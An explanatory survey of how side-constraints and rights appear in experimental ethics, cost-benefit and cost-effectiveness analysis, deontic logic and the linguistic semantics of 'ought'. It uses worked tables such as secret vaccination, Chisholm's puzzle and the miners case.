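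Six further tasks made the better result depend on doing something that a person might object to.

| Task | What the better result required | Share who refused |
|---|---|---|
| Bribe | Letting another participant have 2 euros so that they would direct 20 euros to the charity, instead of giving it 15 | 20% |
| Saving lives | Redirecting a donation away from one group of patients, to save three lives instead of one | 22% |
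| Group donation | Giving up a symbolic vote for a donation that others had already cancelled, so that someone would get 2 euros | 32% |
| Red lights | Breaking a pointless rule in order to keep more of one's own money | 37% |
| Lie | Misleading another participant, at a cost to them of 2 euros, so that the charity would get 15 | 39% |
| Statement | Anonymously declaring support for the destruction of the environment, so that the charity would get 15 euros | 44% |

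The second task is a version of the trolley problem with real lives at stake. A donation of 380 euros would treat five people with tuberculosis in one Indian state, saving one life on average. Participants could redirect it to another state, where the experimenters would triple it and so save three. The choice was hypothetical for some participants and had a 10% chance of being carried out for others. The shares who refused to redirect the money, 21% and 24%, did not differ significantly.

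Confusion does not explain the refusals. When 122 other people faced versions of the tasks in which the better result required nothing objectionable, between 88% and 96% chose it.

But refusing in one task only weakly predicted refusing in another. The highest of the fifteen correlations between tasks was 0.19, whereas correlations between tasks that measured generosity and trust were mostly between 0.30 and 0.40. Almost nobody refused in all six tasks. About 10% never refused, close to the 9% or so that the shares in the table imply if the six choices were unrelated.

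A single number for how "deontological" someone is would therefore predict very little in these tasks. People's commitment to any particular duty may still be stable. The Unjournal, which publishes expert evaluations of research, points out that someone can care about lying and not about bribery. In its summary, The Unjournal also doubts that the games involve the intended norms, since letting a participant have 2 euros is not much like bribing an official, and the lie is more like a bluff in poker. Capraro (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Ends versus Means"*, adds that the life-saving task may misrepresent Kant's categorical imperative.

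That last task is also a poor test of side-constraints. Many people who accept them think you may turn a trolley from five people towards one, and neither group of patients clearly has a right to the donation. Someone who believed in constraints against lying and killing could redirect the money and refuse to lie. In the experiment, that person would count as switching between moral principles, despite following one theory throughout. Even if people do switch, their behaviour does not show which principle is correct.

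In November 2024 Bénabou and colleagues registered another experiment to test whether participants prefer to leave such choices to chance. Such a preference might indicate that people feel torn between principles, rather than confidently applying a different one in each task.

### Minimising breaches or keeping a constraint

Participants in these tasks could never break a rule to prevent more breaches of the same rule, which is the situation that separates side-constraints from goals. *Side Constraints and the Structure of Commonsense Ethics* (Lopez, Zamzow, Gill and colleagues, 2009) addresses the place of such constraints in ordinary moral thought. A direct test might ask whether you may tell one lie to stop five other people from telling similar lies. Asking only whether you may lie to help a charity would not distinguish a constraint from a goal, because someone who wants as few lies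 as possible might also refuse.

If someone refuses to tell one lie to prevent five others, their honesty could still be modelled as a preference, since an agent-relative ranking could produce the same refusal. It would help to also ask people which result they would rather see. Those who say that you must not lie, but would rather that the one lie had replaced the other five, accept a quiet constraint. A utilitarian of rights could agree that many people think this way and reply that they are mistaken.

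## Rights in cost-benefit and cost-effectiveness analysis

Economists who advise governments also have to decide whether to weigh a duty against other things or treat it as a limit. Their two most common methods, cost-benefit analysis and cost-effectiveness analysis, reduce each policy to a single number.

In cost-benefit analysis, the analyst puts a money value on each effect of a policy, usually by estimating what the people affected would pay to have it or avoid it. The analyst discounts future effects, subtracts the costs from the benefits, and recommends the policy with the highest net benefit. Cost-effectiveness analysis measures the main benefit in non-monetary units and compares policies by their cost per unit. In health policy the unit is often the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), or one lost year of healthy life. Someone who lives for five years with a condition that removes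 a fifth of full health, and then dies ten years early, loses 5 × 0.2 + 10 = 11 DALYs.

### A policy that scores highest and infringes a right

Suppose a health service can vaccinate children after asking their parents, or vaccinate them secretly at school. The secret programme is cheaper and reaches more children. In the table, each DALY prevented is worth £30,000.

| Programme | Cost | DALYs prevented | Cost per DALY | Net benefit |
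|---|---|---|---|---|
| With consent | £10 million | 1,000 | £10,000 | £20 million |
| In secret | £8 million | 1,600 | £5,000 | £40 million |

The secret programme ranks higher under both methods because nothing in the table represents the parents' right to decide. A cost-benefit analyst could include the right by asking what parents would pay to keep it. If 20,000 parents would each pay £500, the secret programme's net benefit falls by £10 million, but it still ranks higher. This treats the right as one more cost, which would be smaller if the parents were poorer, because they could afford to pay less. The analyst could instead ask how much compensation each parent would demand for losing the right. But if one parent would refuse any sum, the cost is infinite, and that parent's objection outweighs every possible benefit.

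### Whether the methods presuppose consequentialism

Zamir and Medina (2017), in *Deontological Morality and Economic Analysis of Law*, classify welfare economics, the theory behind cost-benefit analysis, as a consequentialist moral theory. In its basic form, it gives no intrinsic weight to prohibitions on harming people, lying or breaking promises, and it does not let people put their own interests before the overall good. Other philosophers and economists reply that analysts can add such concerns to the calculation.

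S. Andrew Schroeder thinks both sides have a point. Many advocates of cost-effectiveness analysis hold non-consequentialist views and use the method for its practical advantages, as in the pragmatic argument for consequentialising. They can do so without believing that only outcomes matter, but they have to enter every moral concern as a term in the total, and any concern left out has no effect on the result.

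This would matter less if decision-makers treated the total as one piece of advice and applied their moral limits afterwards. Schroeder replies that decision-makers often rely on these analyses without fully understanding what the analysts included, as economists admit.

Schroeder's evidence comes from the design of the DALY. In 1996 Christopher Murray proposed adjusting the measure for an ethical value only if many people held that value after deliberation, for reasons that seemed persuasive and did not conflict with important ideals. He cited a good deal of evidence that most people care how health is distributed as well as how much of it there is, but he left distribution out because the evidence conflicted and the basis for the concern was contentious. Schroeder objects that this procedure favours the simplest sum, since it required a consensus to include a concern for distribution but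 not to leave it out.

The later history of the DALY supports only part of this complaint. The original measure was more complex than the simplest sum, because it gave extra weight to years of young adulthood and discounted future years. The Global Burden of Disease study for 2010, which Murray led, dropped both adjustments. Neither version gave extra weight to people who were worse off, but the appeal of a simple default cannot fully explain this omission, since the designers had included contested values in the first version.

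The case is also only indirect evidence about rights, because a concern for distribution is not a right. If the secret vaccinations mostly helped poor children, giving extra weight to the poor would raise the secret programme's score without protecting the parents' right to decide. Some rights concern distribution, such as a right to a minimum of health care, but a constraint against treating people without consent does not. Still, distribution is comparatively easy to add to a total, since the analyst only has to give some people's gains more weight. If analysts leave out even distribution, they seem unlikely to include constraints unless someone insists.

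### What official guidance requires

In the United States, federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of major regulations since 1993. The Office of Management and Budget tells them how to do so in Circular A-4. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) explains that a revision in November 2023 let agencies use distributional weights based on the marginal utility of income. These weights reflect the idea that an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. The Trump administration rescinded the revision in early 2025 and restored the 2003 version, in which the Office asks agencies to describe distributional effects separately from the total. Robinson, of Harvard's Center for Health Decision Science, has traced this history.

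In Britain, the 2022 edition of the Treasury's Green Book also permits distributional weights. Under its recommended formula, £1 for someone with half the median income counts as about £2.50.

Fleurbaey and Hammitt (2024) defend weighting against the charge that it forces one set of values on everybody, arguing that the underlying method can express many moral views. They add that all the current alternatives to unweighted analysis give less priority to the interests of richer groups, so unweighted analysis is not neutral about distribution.

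Rights mostly limit policy from outside the cost-benefit calculation. An American agency cannot adopt an unconstitutional regulation, however high its net benefit, and British human rights law generally forbids public authorities to violate protected rights. This resembles Nozick's rule, since the law excludes some policies and analysts rank the rest by net benefit. The approach works well for rights the law already recognises, but it doesn't help an analyst who thinks people have a moral right the law has overlooked, or a legislature deciding which rights to create.

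### Thresholds that a policy must pass

Zamir and Medina propose including moral constraints in cost-benefit analysis. Their book *Law, Economics, and Morality* (2010) defends moderate deontology, which accepts constraints but allows enough good to outweigh them. They express these constraints as threshold functions, which specify how much good a policy must do before it may infringe a constraint.

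A simple additive threshold permits a policy if its benefits (*B*) exceed the harm to the people whose rights it infringes (*H*) by at least a fixed amount. A simple multiplicative threshold permits it if *B* is at least some multiple of *H*. The table uses a fixed amount of £50 million and a multiple of 5.

| Policy | Harm | Benefit | Additive threshold | Multiplicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
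| Minor infringement | £2 million | £20 million | Forbidden: 20 − 2 is less than 50 | Permitted: 20 is more than 5 × 2 |
| Grave infringement | £100 million | £200 million | Permitted: 200 − 100 is more than 50 | Forbidden: 200 is less than 5 × 100 |

The additive threshold protects strongly against minor infringements but adds little protection when the harm is large. The multiplicative threshold becomes stricter as the harm grows, but it lets a government infringe a right for a modest gain if the harm is small. Requiring the benefit to exceed 5*H* plus £50 million would provide both kinds of protection and forbid both policies.

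Whether a policy passes the additive threshold also depends on what counts as one policy. Five minor infringements like the one in the table would each fail, but they would pass if the government combined them into a single programme with a benefit of £100 million and a harm of £10 million. Setting the threshold at a fixed amount for each person whose rights the policy infringes would close this loophole. The multiplicative threshold avoids the problem because combining the five leaves the ratio of benefit to harm unchanged.

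Cost-benefit analysis can include both thresholds in the total by subtracting a fixed penalty for the additive one and counting the harm five times for the multiplicative one. It can therefore accommodate outweighable constraints while still maximising, but someone has to choose the penalty or the multiplier. In the vaccination example, before counting what parents would pay, the consent programme ranks first only if the penalty exceeds £20 million, so an official who already favours the secret programme has a reason to set it lower.

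### Rights as floors for every generation

The people whose rights are at stake may also not exist yet. When an analyst discounts future welfare, a large enough gain for people now can justify almost any loss for people later. Long and Martinet (2016), in *How to Take Rights Seriously*, respond by representing rights as floors or ceilings that hold for all generations, such as a minimum level of consumption or a maximum concentration of greenhouse gases.

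Society cannot set these limits wherever it likes, because if the floors are too high, no possible course of development satisfies them. Tippit (2014), in *Modeling exogenous moral norms*, describes the same problem in Timur Kuran's model of an individual conscience. Kuran calls it "moral overload" when nothing a person can afford to do meets all the minimum standards their values set. Long and Martinet avoid overload by letting society choose the floors from those it can actually sustain. It chooses the floors and the path of development together, so as to maximise

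θ × *R*(floors) + (1 − θ) × *W*

*W* is the discounted sum of every generation's utility, *R* measures the value of guaranteeing the floors, and θ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on rights. This form follows from five axioms. One requires the ranking to be continuous, which rules out lexical priority for rights.

To illustrate the choice, suppose two generations share 12 units of a resource that does not grow. A unit adds 1 to *W* if the first generation consumes it and ½ if the second does. A floor of *m* guarantees each generation at least *m* units, so *m* can be at most 6. Let the value of the floor be *m* − *m*²/16, so that each increase adds less value than the last.

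| Weight of rights (θ) | Best floor | First generation | Second generation | *W* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓ or less | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| ½ | 4 | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| ⅔ or more | 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 |

With no floor, the first generation consumes everything. At θ = ½, society raises the floor until a further increase would reduce welfare by as much as it adds in rights. At θ = ⅔, it sets the highest feasible floor, and the two generations get equal shares despite the discounting. Long and Martinet obtain a similar result in a standard model of an economy that depends on machinery and an exhaustible resource. In that model, discounted utilitarianism lets consumption fall towards zero in the long run, but constant consumption can be best if the weight of rights is high enough. The floor then also affects the discount rate the government should use to assess investment projects, so it changes ordinary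 cost-benefit calculations.

Once society has chosen the floors, they work much like constraints, since no benefit to one generation can justify pushing another below them. But society chooses them by trading rights against welfare, and when θ is low the second generation has no protection. Long and Martinet describe θ as the political weight of people who care about something besides welfare. Someone who thinks future people have a right to a tolerable climate will deny that the right depends on its supporters' political weight.

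### Policies that everyone thinks worse

Threshold functions and floors both give weight to something other than how well off people are. Kaplow and Shavell (2004), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, defend a theorem they published in 2001, which says that every continuous criterion of this kind will sometimes rank one policy above another that everyone prefers. The proof takes four steps:

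1. If a criterion gives weight to something besides welfare, there are two policies, *x* and *y*, that leave each person equally well off, although the criterion ranks *x* higher.
2. Change *y* by giving everyone a little more of some good that they all want, and call the result *z*. Everyone prefers *z* to *y*, and therefore to *x*.
3. The criterion is continuous in that good, so a small enough gift changes the score too little to close the gap between *x* and *y*. The criterion still ranks *x* above *z*.
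4. So the criterion favours *x*, although everyone prefers *z*.

For example, suppose two people each have a utility of 10 under both *x* and *y*, but *y* infringes a right, for which the criterion subtracts 3. The scores are 20 and 17. Raising both people's utility under *y* to 11 gives a score of 22 − 3 = 19, so the criterion still ranks *x* higher, although both people are better off under *y*. Kaplow and Shavell's own example is the principle that the punishment should fit the crime. Someone who holds this principle is not indifferent between a legal system in which punishments always fit and one in which they never do, even if both produce identical utilities. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that anyone who accepts the Pareto principle must reject all such principles.

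Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Howard Chang replied in 2003 that the theorem is valid but narrower than it looks, because it concerns a single society whose members have fixed utility functions. Social choice theorists usually also require a welfarist method to treat societies with different preferences alike, and extending the theorem that far takes further assumptions. Kaplow and Shavell accept this but consider it irrelevant, because the principles they criticise already give weight to something besides utility within a single society. Their response is correct for rights, which are supposed to constrain each society's decisions.

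Giving up continuity does not help much. If *x* ranks above *y* only because *y* infringes a right, and *z* is *y* plus a gain for everyone, the Pareto principle still ranks *z* above *x*. The right must then give way to any gain that everyone shares, however small.

A government could instead apply the Pareto principle first, discarding any policy that everyone thinks worse than some alternative, and then choose whichever remaining policy infringes the fewest rights. Kaplow and Shavell's theorem does not cover this rule, because the rule gives no policy a fixed score. Oddly, though, the rule's choice between two policies can depend on whether a third is available. Suppose *a* infringes no rights, *b* infringes one and *c* infringes two. Everyone prefers *c* to *a*, and people disagree about the other pairs. If only *a* and *b* are available, the government chooses *a*. If *c* is available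 too, the government discards *a* and chooses *b*, so it infringes a right because of an option it does not take. No single ranking of the policies can match this rule, because it would have to place *a* above *b* for the first menu and *b* above *a* for the second.

The most direct reply is to deny that the Pareto principle applies where rights are at stake. Sen drew this conclusion from the liberal paradox, and Cote applies the principle only among states that infringe nobody's rights. The reply's force depends on whether people can waive the right in question. If everyone prefers *z*, so does the person whose right it infringes, who would presumably consent if asked. With consent there is usually no infringement, and so no reason for the criterion to rank *z* below *x*. The conflict remains when the government does not ask, as when it compulsorily buys a house for more than the owner would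 have accepted. A defender of rights can reasonably say that preferring a result is not the same as agreeing to it, and that the government should have asked.

Suppose Long and Martinet's method sets a floor for biodiversity so high that every generation, including the last, would prefer a lower one. Nobody can ask future generations for their consent, and no generation can consent on behalf of the others, so supporters of the floor cannot use the defence based on consent. They must either lower the floor or argue that people can have a right to something they would all rather exchange for something else.

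## Constraints in deontic logic

Deontic logic studies what follows from claims about what people must, may or ought to do. Its standard version needs no ranking of possible worlds, because it only separates acceptable worlds from unacceptable ones. Logicians introduced rankings to handle duties that arise after someone has done wrong, and later to describe acts that go beyond duty. Once a logic ranks worlds, anyone who believes in side-constraints has to ask what the ranking measures.

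### Acceptable and unacceptable worlds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out the standard semantics. Relative to the actual world, some possible worlds are acceptable, meaning that everything obligatory happens in them. "It ought to be that *p*" is true if and only if *p* holds in every acceptable world. *p* is permissible if it holds in at least one acceptable world and impermissible if it holds in none. The semantics assumes at least one world is always acceptable.

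The semantics of deontic logic suits absolute constraints well. To represent an absolute ban on killing innocent people, a logician counts every world in which someone breaks it as unacceptable, however much good the killing does, and doesn't have to choose a weight or a penalty. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* points out, the semantics ranks worlds only by sorting them into acceptable and unacceptable. It therefore treats a world with one broken promise and a world with a massacre as equally unacceptable.

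The sorting also causes trouble when one person has a duty because another has violated a right. Suppose that someone has robbed Smith, and that Jones ought to help him. If we write this as "it ought to be that Smith has been robbed and Jones helps him", both parts hold in every acceptable world, which implies that Smith ought to have been robbed. Logicians call this the Good Samaritan paradox.

### Duties that arise after a wrong

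In 1963 Roderick Chisholm published a harder puzzle, which consists of four claims that seem consistent and independent of one another:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

The first two claims imply that Jones goes and tells his neighbours in every acceptable world, so he ought to tell them. The last two imply that he ought not to tell them. But there is at least one acceptable world, and he cannot both tell them and not tell them in it.

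We could avoid the contradiction by reading claim 3 as "it ought to be that if he does not go, he does not tell them". This follows from claim 1 alone, since there are no acceptable worlds in which he stays at home. But "it ought to be that if he does not go, he *does* tell them" follows for the same reason. The standard semantics cannot represent which of two wrong courses is less bad.

A ranking can. In a semantics that Bengt Hansson published in 1969, "if *p*, it ought to be that *q*" is true when *q* holds in all the best worlds in which *p* holds. One suitable ranking for Jones is:

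| Rank | Does Jones go? | Does he tell them? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | No |
| 4 | No | Yes |

The first world is the best overall, so Jones ought to go and ought to tell them. The third is the best world in which he stays at home, so if he does not go, he ought not to tell them.

An unconditional "ought" now depends on the best worlds overall rather than the acceptable ones. This change alone does not commit anyone to maximising the good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if the ranking is complete and transitive and there are always some best worlds, the unconditional "ought" obeys the same logic as before. We can turn any set of acceptable worlds into the set of best worlds by ranking them equally and putting every other world below them, which works like Nozick's "gimmicky" function.

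Conditional duties need a ranking with more than two levels, and they raise a problem for believers in constraints. In an example from James Forrester, if Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently. This is true on a ranking that puts not killing first, killing gently second and killing brutally third. Suppose Doe will kill her, although he could easily refrain. Some logicians think that when the condition of a conditional duty is true, we can infer the duty itself. On their view, Doe ought to kill his mother gently, and since he cannot do that without killing her, he ought to kill her.

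No one who believes in a constraint against killing can accept this. The inference is invalid in Hansson's semantics, because Doe does not kill his mother in the best worlds overall. Other logicians allow the inference only when the condition is settled, meaning that the person can no longer change it. This restriction gives the right result for Smith, since Jones cannot undo the robbery, and Doe still has the duty not to kill.

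### Van Fraassen's objection

Bas van Fraassen objected in 1973 to basing deontic logic on a ranking. Innala (2000), in *On the Non-Neutrality of Deontic Logic*, reconstructs his argument against the axiological thesis, the view that people ought to do something if and only if some scale of value ranks it as better overall.

1. It is a tenable ethical position that some moral conflicts cannot be resolved.
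2. The axiological thesis rules out such conflicts.
3. Metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and mean, should not rule out tenable ethical positions.
4. So the axiological thesis does not belong to metaethics, and deontic logic should not rest on it.

David's two promises show how the structure of the logic rules out conflicts. If he ought to call his wife at five and also ought not to, then in every best world he both calls her and does not. A complete ranking with a best world rules this out, just as Brown's theorem rules out dilemmas. Simply dividing worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones also rules it out, so the problem does not come only from ranking.

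If we allow there to be no acceptable worlds, too much becomes obligatory. Every claim then holds in all the acceptable worlds, because there are none in which it fails, so David ought to call his wife, ought not to call her, and ought to burn down his house. Innala, who rejects dilemmas, suggests that this would be less damaging if obligations were relative to persons and times. Everything would be obligatory for David at five o'clock, which might fairly describe someone who has no way to act morally, and ordinary distinctions would return afterwards. But David would still need to know at five o'clock that arson is worse than a missed call.

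Innala mainly replies that van Fraassen demands more neutrality than any philosophical logic can provide. For example, a logic of time that suits Newton's universe differs from one that suits Einstein's, and classical logic excludes theories that accept true contradictions. Innala thinks rankings come closest to neutrality because the same formal structure can represent many moral theories. It can also represent non-moral duties. John morally ought not to pour boiling water over Katie, but if they are engineers testing protective clothing, he may have a professional duty to do so, which a different ranking represents.

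No logic is neutral about everything, but some exclude fewer moral theories than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several that allow duties to conflict. One kind drops the rule that if you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both. David can then have two incompatible duties without having a duty to do the impossible. But dropping the rule also blocks some ordinary reasoning. If you ought to visit Tom, and ought to give him a letter if you visit him, you can no longer infer that you ought to give him the letter. More recent systems suspend the rule only for duties that conflict. Someone who denies that conflicts exist can use such a system and add that denial as an assumption, so it is a more neutral starting point than a ranking with a guaranteed best world.

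Innala also argues that apparent dilemmas are not real ones. In Jean-Paul Sartre's example, a young man must choose between fighting for Free France and staying with his sick mother. If one choice is better, Innala says, he ought to make it. If neither is, perhaps because the values are incommensurable, the choices count as equal and he must do one or the other. But if they were exactly equal, a slight improvement to one, such as a more comfortable train to the front, would make it the one he ought to choose, which seems unlikely.

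Innala claims that rankings are flexible, which helps believers in constraints because they can choose a ranking that puts their own violations low. Innala's preferred theory, which comes from Fred Feldman, instead ranks worlds by their intrinsic value. It holds that you ought to do something if the best world you can reach in which you do it has more intrinsic value than any you can reach in which you don't. Feldman's "ought" is relative to persons and times, but these determine only which worlds someone can reach. The worlds have the same value for everyone, so if the world in which you kill one person has more value than the world in which someone else kills two, you ought to kill the one.

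### From what ought to be to what someone ought to do

"There ought to be no killing" does not say who has a duty to do what. Someone who wants to minimise killings and someone who believes in a side-constraint can both accept it. To distinguish the two views, logicians add an operator for agency, "you see to it that". Its position matters:

| Claim | What it asks of you |
|---|---|
| It ought to be that there is no killing. | Nothing in particular |
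| It ought to be that you see to it that there is no killing. | To prevent killings by anyone |
| It ought to be that you do not see to it that there is a killing. | Not to kill |

The last claim comes closest to a side-constraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction with a candle. Jane Doe can obey a duty not to light it by leaving it alone, but if she has to see to it that it stays unlit, she may need to lock it in a box so that nobody else can light it.

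Mentioning the agent is still not enough if everyone's duties depend on the same ranking. Suppose that either you or another person will kill someone, but not both. A believer in constraints wants to say that, given this, you ought not to be the killer and the other person ought not to be the killer either. No single ranking makes both claims true, which is the familiar conflict between two agents who face the same menu. In 1996 Christen Krogh and Henning Herrestad attached the "ought" to a person, which would allow the ranking to differ from one person to another.

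John Horty's *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001) criticises the idea that you ought to do something exactly when it ought to be the case that you do it. Suppose you have $5 and can gamble it, ending up with $10 if you win and nothing if you lose. In the best world you gamble and win, so it ought to be the case that you gamble. But without knowing the odds, it seems wrong to say that you ought to gamble. Sven Danielsson replied that similar problems arise when no agency is involved. If so, the fault may lie in looking only at the best worlds.

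Horty's alternative compares actions. In his model, time branches like a tree, and each complete path through it is a history with a value. An action narrows the possible histories to a group, and the agent sees to it that *p* if *p* holds in all of them. One action beats another if its results are at least as good whatever other people and nature do, and sometimes better. You ought to see to it that *p* if every unbeaten action guarantees *p*. Neither gambling nor keeping your money beats the other, so you have no duty to do either.

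Duties in this logic still come from the value of histories. If those values are the same for everyone, Nair's case of the two strangers with buttons causes the same problem as it does for any single ranking. Horty's rule requires both strangers to press only if the history in which both press is better than the one in which neither does, even though more murders occur in it. Giving each stranger separate values would avoid this problem, but it would make the ranking agent-relative again.

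*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) uses a probabilistic version of Horty's logic to impose norms on a program that learns from rewards. A home care robot, for example, might earn more reward for finishing its tasks quickly, but have to respect the custom that breakfast follows the shower. The paper's algorithm searches for a policy with a high total reward among those that satisfy the norm. It is guaranteed only to reach a policy that no single permitted change would improve, and in some tests it missed the best permitted policy.

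Although this looks like Nozick's rule of pursuing a goal within constraints, the logic defines an obligation as whatever results from maximising expected value, so the norm corresponds to a second, hidden reward. The program in effect maximises its ordinary reward among the policies that maximise the hidden one, which gives the hidden reward lexical priority. Makarova and Abbas never specify the hidden reward, and they notice a circularity, since a designer may need a logical statement of what the norm requires before deciding which histories deserve the highest deontic value. If so, the program can obey that statement directly, and deriving duty from value seems unnecessary.

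### McNamara's ranking of acceptable worlds

Rankings are more useful for describing acts beyond duty. In *Doing Well Enough*, McNamara imagines a fire so dangerous that even the firefighters have no duty to attempt a rescue. A passing mailwoman runs in and saves a baby, suffering severe burns. In standard deontic logic her act is merely optional, like tying one's left shoelace first, because it happens in some acceptable worlds and not in others.

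McNamara keeps the set of acceptable worlds and ranks its members. Suppose two children, Tim and Tara, are trapped in different parts of the building. You may run down the street, pull the fire alarm and wait there to direct the firefighters, or you may go in yourself.

| Rank among acceptable worlds | What you do |
|---|---|
| Highest | Rescue both children |
| Middle | Rescue only one child |
| Lowest | Pull the alarm and wait |

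The system defines several moral categories from this one ranking:

- An act is obligatory if you do it in every acceptable world.
- Doing the minimum involves an act if, from some acceptable world downwards, you do it in every acceptable world.
- Doing the maximum involves an act if, from some acceptable world upwards, you do it in every acceptable world.
- An act is beyond duty, or supererogatory, if you do it in at least one acceptable world and doing the minimum involves not doing it.
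- An act is morally indifferent if, at every level, you do it in some acceptable worlds and not in others.

Doing the minimum involves waiting by the alarm, but waiting is not obligatory, since you may go in instead. Rescuing only Tim is beyond duty even though it is not the best you could do. The system can also separate "must" from "ought". McNamara argues in *Must I Do What I Ought?* that most deontic logicians conflate the two. You must do what happens in every acceptable world, and you ought to do what the maximum involves. A side-constraint is therefore a claim about what you must not do.

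A review of *Doing well enough* (1996) objects that the definition of supererogation ignores what happens in unacceptable worlds. For example, you leave the alarm if you go in to rescue the children, but also if you pull the alarm and go home, which is forbidden. Leaving the alarm still counts as supererogatory, because you do it in some acceptable worlds but not in the lowest acceptable ones. McNamara can answer that, as the definition says, every *permissible* way of leaving the alarm is better than the minimum, but we would not usually praise someone just for leaving.

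The system assumes that duties never conflict, so it is no help with David's promises. It does accommodate prerogatives because it is not a maximising model. It permits everything in the acceptable set, including the lowest-ranked worlds.

### Acts that are better but wrong

Schroeder asks how this system ranks acts under a theory that combines happiness with absolute constraints. A single ranking places all acts that violate no constraint above all acts that do, and orders the acts within each group by happiness. Schroeder objects that this hides the fact that some acts are better but wrong, such as a doctor secretly vaccinating children against their parents' wishes, or a lawyer tricking a dying billionaire into leaving a fortune to a good cause.

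Suppose that the doctor has a free day and a duty to do at least 6 units of good with it. The doctor has four options:

| Act | Good done | Breaks a constraint? | Place in the single order | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a free clinic all day | 10 | No | 1 | Permitted |
| Run it for the morning | 6 | No | 2 | Permitted |
| Run it for slightly less than the morning | 5 | No | 3 | Forbidden |
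| Secretly vaccinate the children | 9 | Yes | 4 | Forbidden |

The single order ranks the secret vaccinations just below closing the clinic early, as if they were a slightly larger failure of generosity. It does not show that they do more good than a morning at the clinic, which is permitted.

Ranking the two forbidden acts separately by goodness and by compliance with constraints shows how they differ. Closing early ranks high for compliance but too low for goodness to be permitted. The secret vaccinations are forbidden because they rank low for compliance, even though they rank second for goodness. Only the vaccinations do more good than a permitted alternative, so only they are better but wrong.

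Schroeder suggests that the distinction may matter for punishment, forgiveness and restitution. If the duty to be generous is not owed to anyone, the doctor who closes early has wronged nobody in particular. The doctor who vaccinates in secret, however, owes the parents an explanation. We cannot explain this difference by recording how much good each doctor did, or by using a single order that combines goodness with compliance.

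Rules for inferring permission from betterness face the same difficulty. *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics* proposes that whatever is better than something permitted is itself permitted. If "better" means "does more good", this principle permits the doctor to vaccinate the children in secret, because doing so does more good than a morning at the clinic, which is permitted. A believer in constraints can accept the principle only if "better" takes the constraint into account.

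Schroeder acknowledges that McNamara once briefly discussed returning to the two original orders to define certain moral concepts, but could find no published work in which McNamara did so. The objection is therefore that the single order makes the category easy to overlook, not that the logic can never express it.

McNamara's framework may need even less repair than this suggests. *Doing Well Enough* mentions a variant that ranks a wider set of worlds, of which the acceptable worlds are a part. Unless we add an assumption, the best acceptable worlds need not be the best worlds overall. We can therefore rank every world by happiness and use the constraints only to decide which worlds are acceptable. The secret vaccinations then rank between the two permitted options but fall outside the acceptable set, so one ranking is enough as long as it does not also have to determine what is permitted.

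## Constraints and the meaning of "ought" in linguistics

Deontic logicians can choose which inferences a formal language allows, but linguists have to describe the words people already use. People who accept side-constraints and people who reject them use the same word "ought", so a theory of its meaning should let both groups say what they believe. The leading theory explains "ought" in terms of a ranking of possible worlds, and its main rival in terms of expected value.

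### How norms rank worlds

"Ought" can express a moral duty, a legal requirement or advice about chess. From the 1970s onwards the linguist Angelika Kratzer developed a theory in which the word has one meaning and the context supplies the rest. The theory keeps some of the main ideas of earlier logics of conditional duty, as Cariani, in *Deontic Logic and Natural Language*, points out. The context supplies two things:

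- a set of relevant worlds, usually those that match the facts people are taking as fixed
- a set of norms, such as "you keep your promises"

One world is at least as good as another if it satisfies every norm that the other satisfies. "You ought to do A" is true if and only if you do A in all the best relevant worlds, meaning those that no other relevant world surpasses. An "if" clause removes the worlds where it is false, and "ought" then applies to the best of those that remain.

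A constraint can be one of the norms. Suppose you can save five people only by killing one.

| Norms in the context | Satisfied if you kill | Satisfied if you refrain | "You ought not to kill the one" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) You kill nobody. | None | (a) | True |
| (b) As many people as possible survive. | (b) | None | False |
| (a) and (b) | (b) | (a) | False |
| (a), and (c) you kill nobody and as many people survive as that allows | None | (a) and (c) | True |

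In the third row, each world satisfies a norm that the other breaks, so neither ranks above the other and both are best. It is then false that you ought to refrain and false that you ought to kill. The last row gives the constraint priority by writing it into the goal, much as Nozick's rule does.

Von Fintel (2012), in *The best we can (expect to) get?*, illustrates conflicting duties with someone whose tax return and journal review are both due at midnight, with time for only one. On Kratzer's theory, this person ought to finish one or the other, but it is false that they ought to do the tax return and false that they ought to do the review. Someone who believes in moral dilemmas wants both claims to be true. Von Fintel suggests that context could supply several sets of norms, and that "you ought to do it" could be true if at least one set demands the act. This would also explain why it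 sounds wrong to tell the person "you don't have to do your taxes".

### The miners

The philosophers Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane popularized the following case in 2010. Ten miners are together in either shaft A or shaft B, and you think both equally likely. A flood is coming, and you have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. The table shows how many miners will survive.

| | Miners in A | Miners in B | Expected survivors |
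|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Three sentences all seem true: "we ought to block neither shaft", "if the miners are in A, we ought to block A", and "if the miners are in B, we ought to block B". No fixed ranking of worlds makes all three true:

1. If the first sentence is true, we block neither shaft in any of the best worlds. Choose one of these worlds, and suppose the miners are in A there.
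2. No relevant world surpasses this one, so it is still among the best after the clause "if the miners are in A" has removed some of the others.
3. We block neither shaft in this world, so the second sentence is false.
4. If the miners are in B in the chosen world, the third sentence is false for the same reason.

Von Fintel replies that Kratzer's theory can handle the sentences. In every relevant world we don't know where the miners are, so we gamble with ten lives even if we block the right shaft. If the norms count against such gambles, blocking neither shaft ranks highest. In the two conditionals, "ought" then has a different sense, which depends on the facts and not on what we know. Von Fintel thinks other conditionals of this kind are short for "if we *learn* that...".

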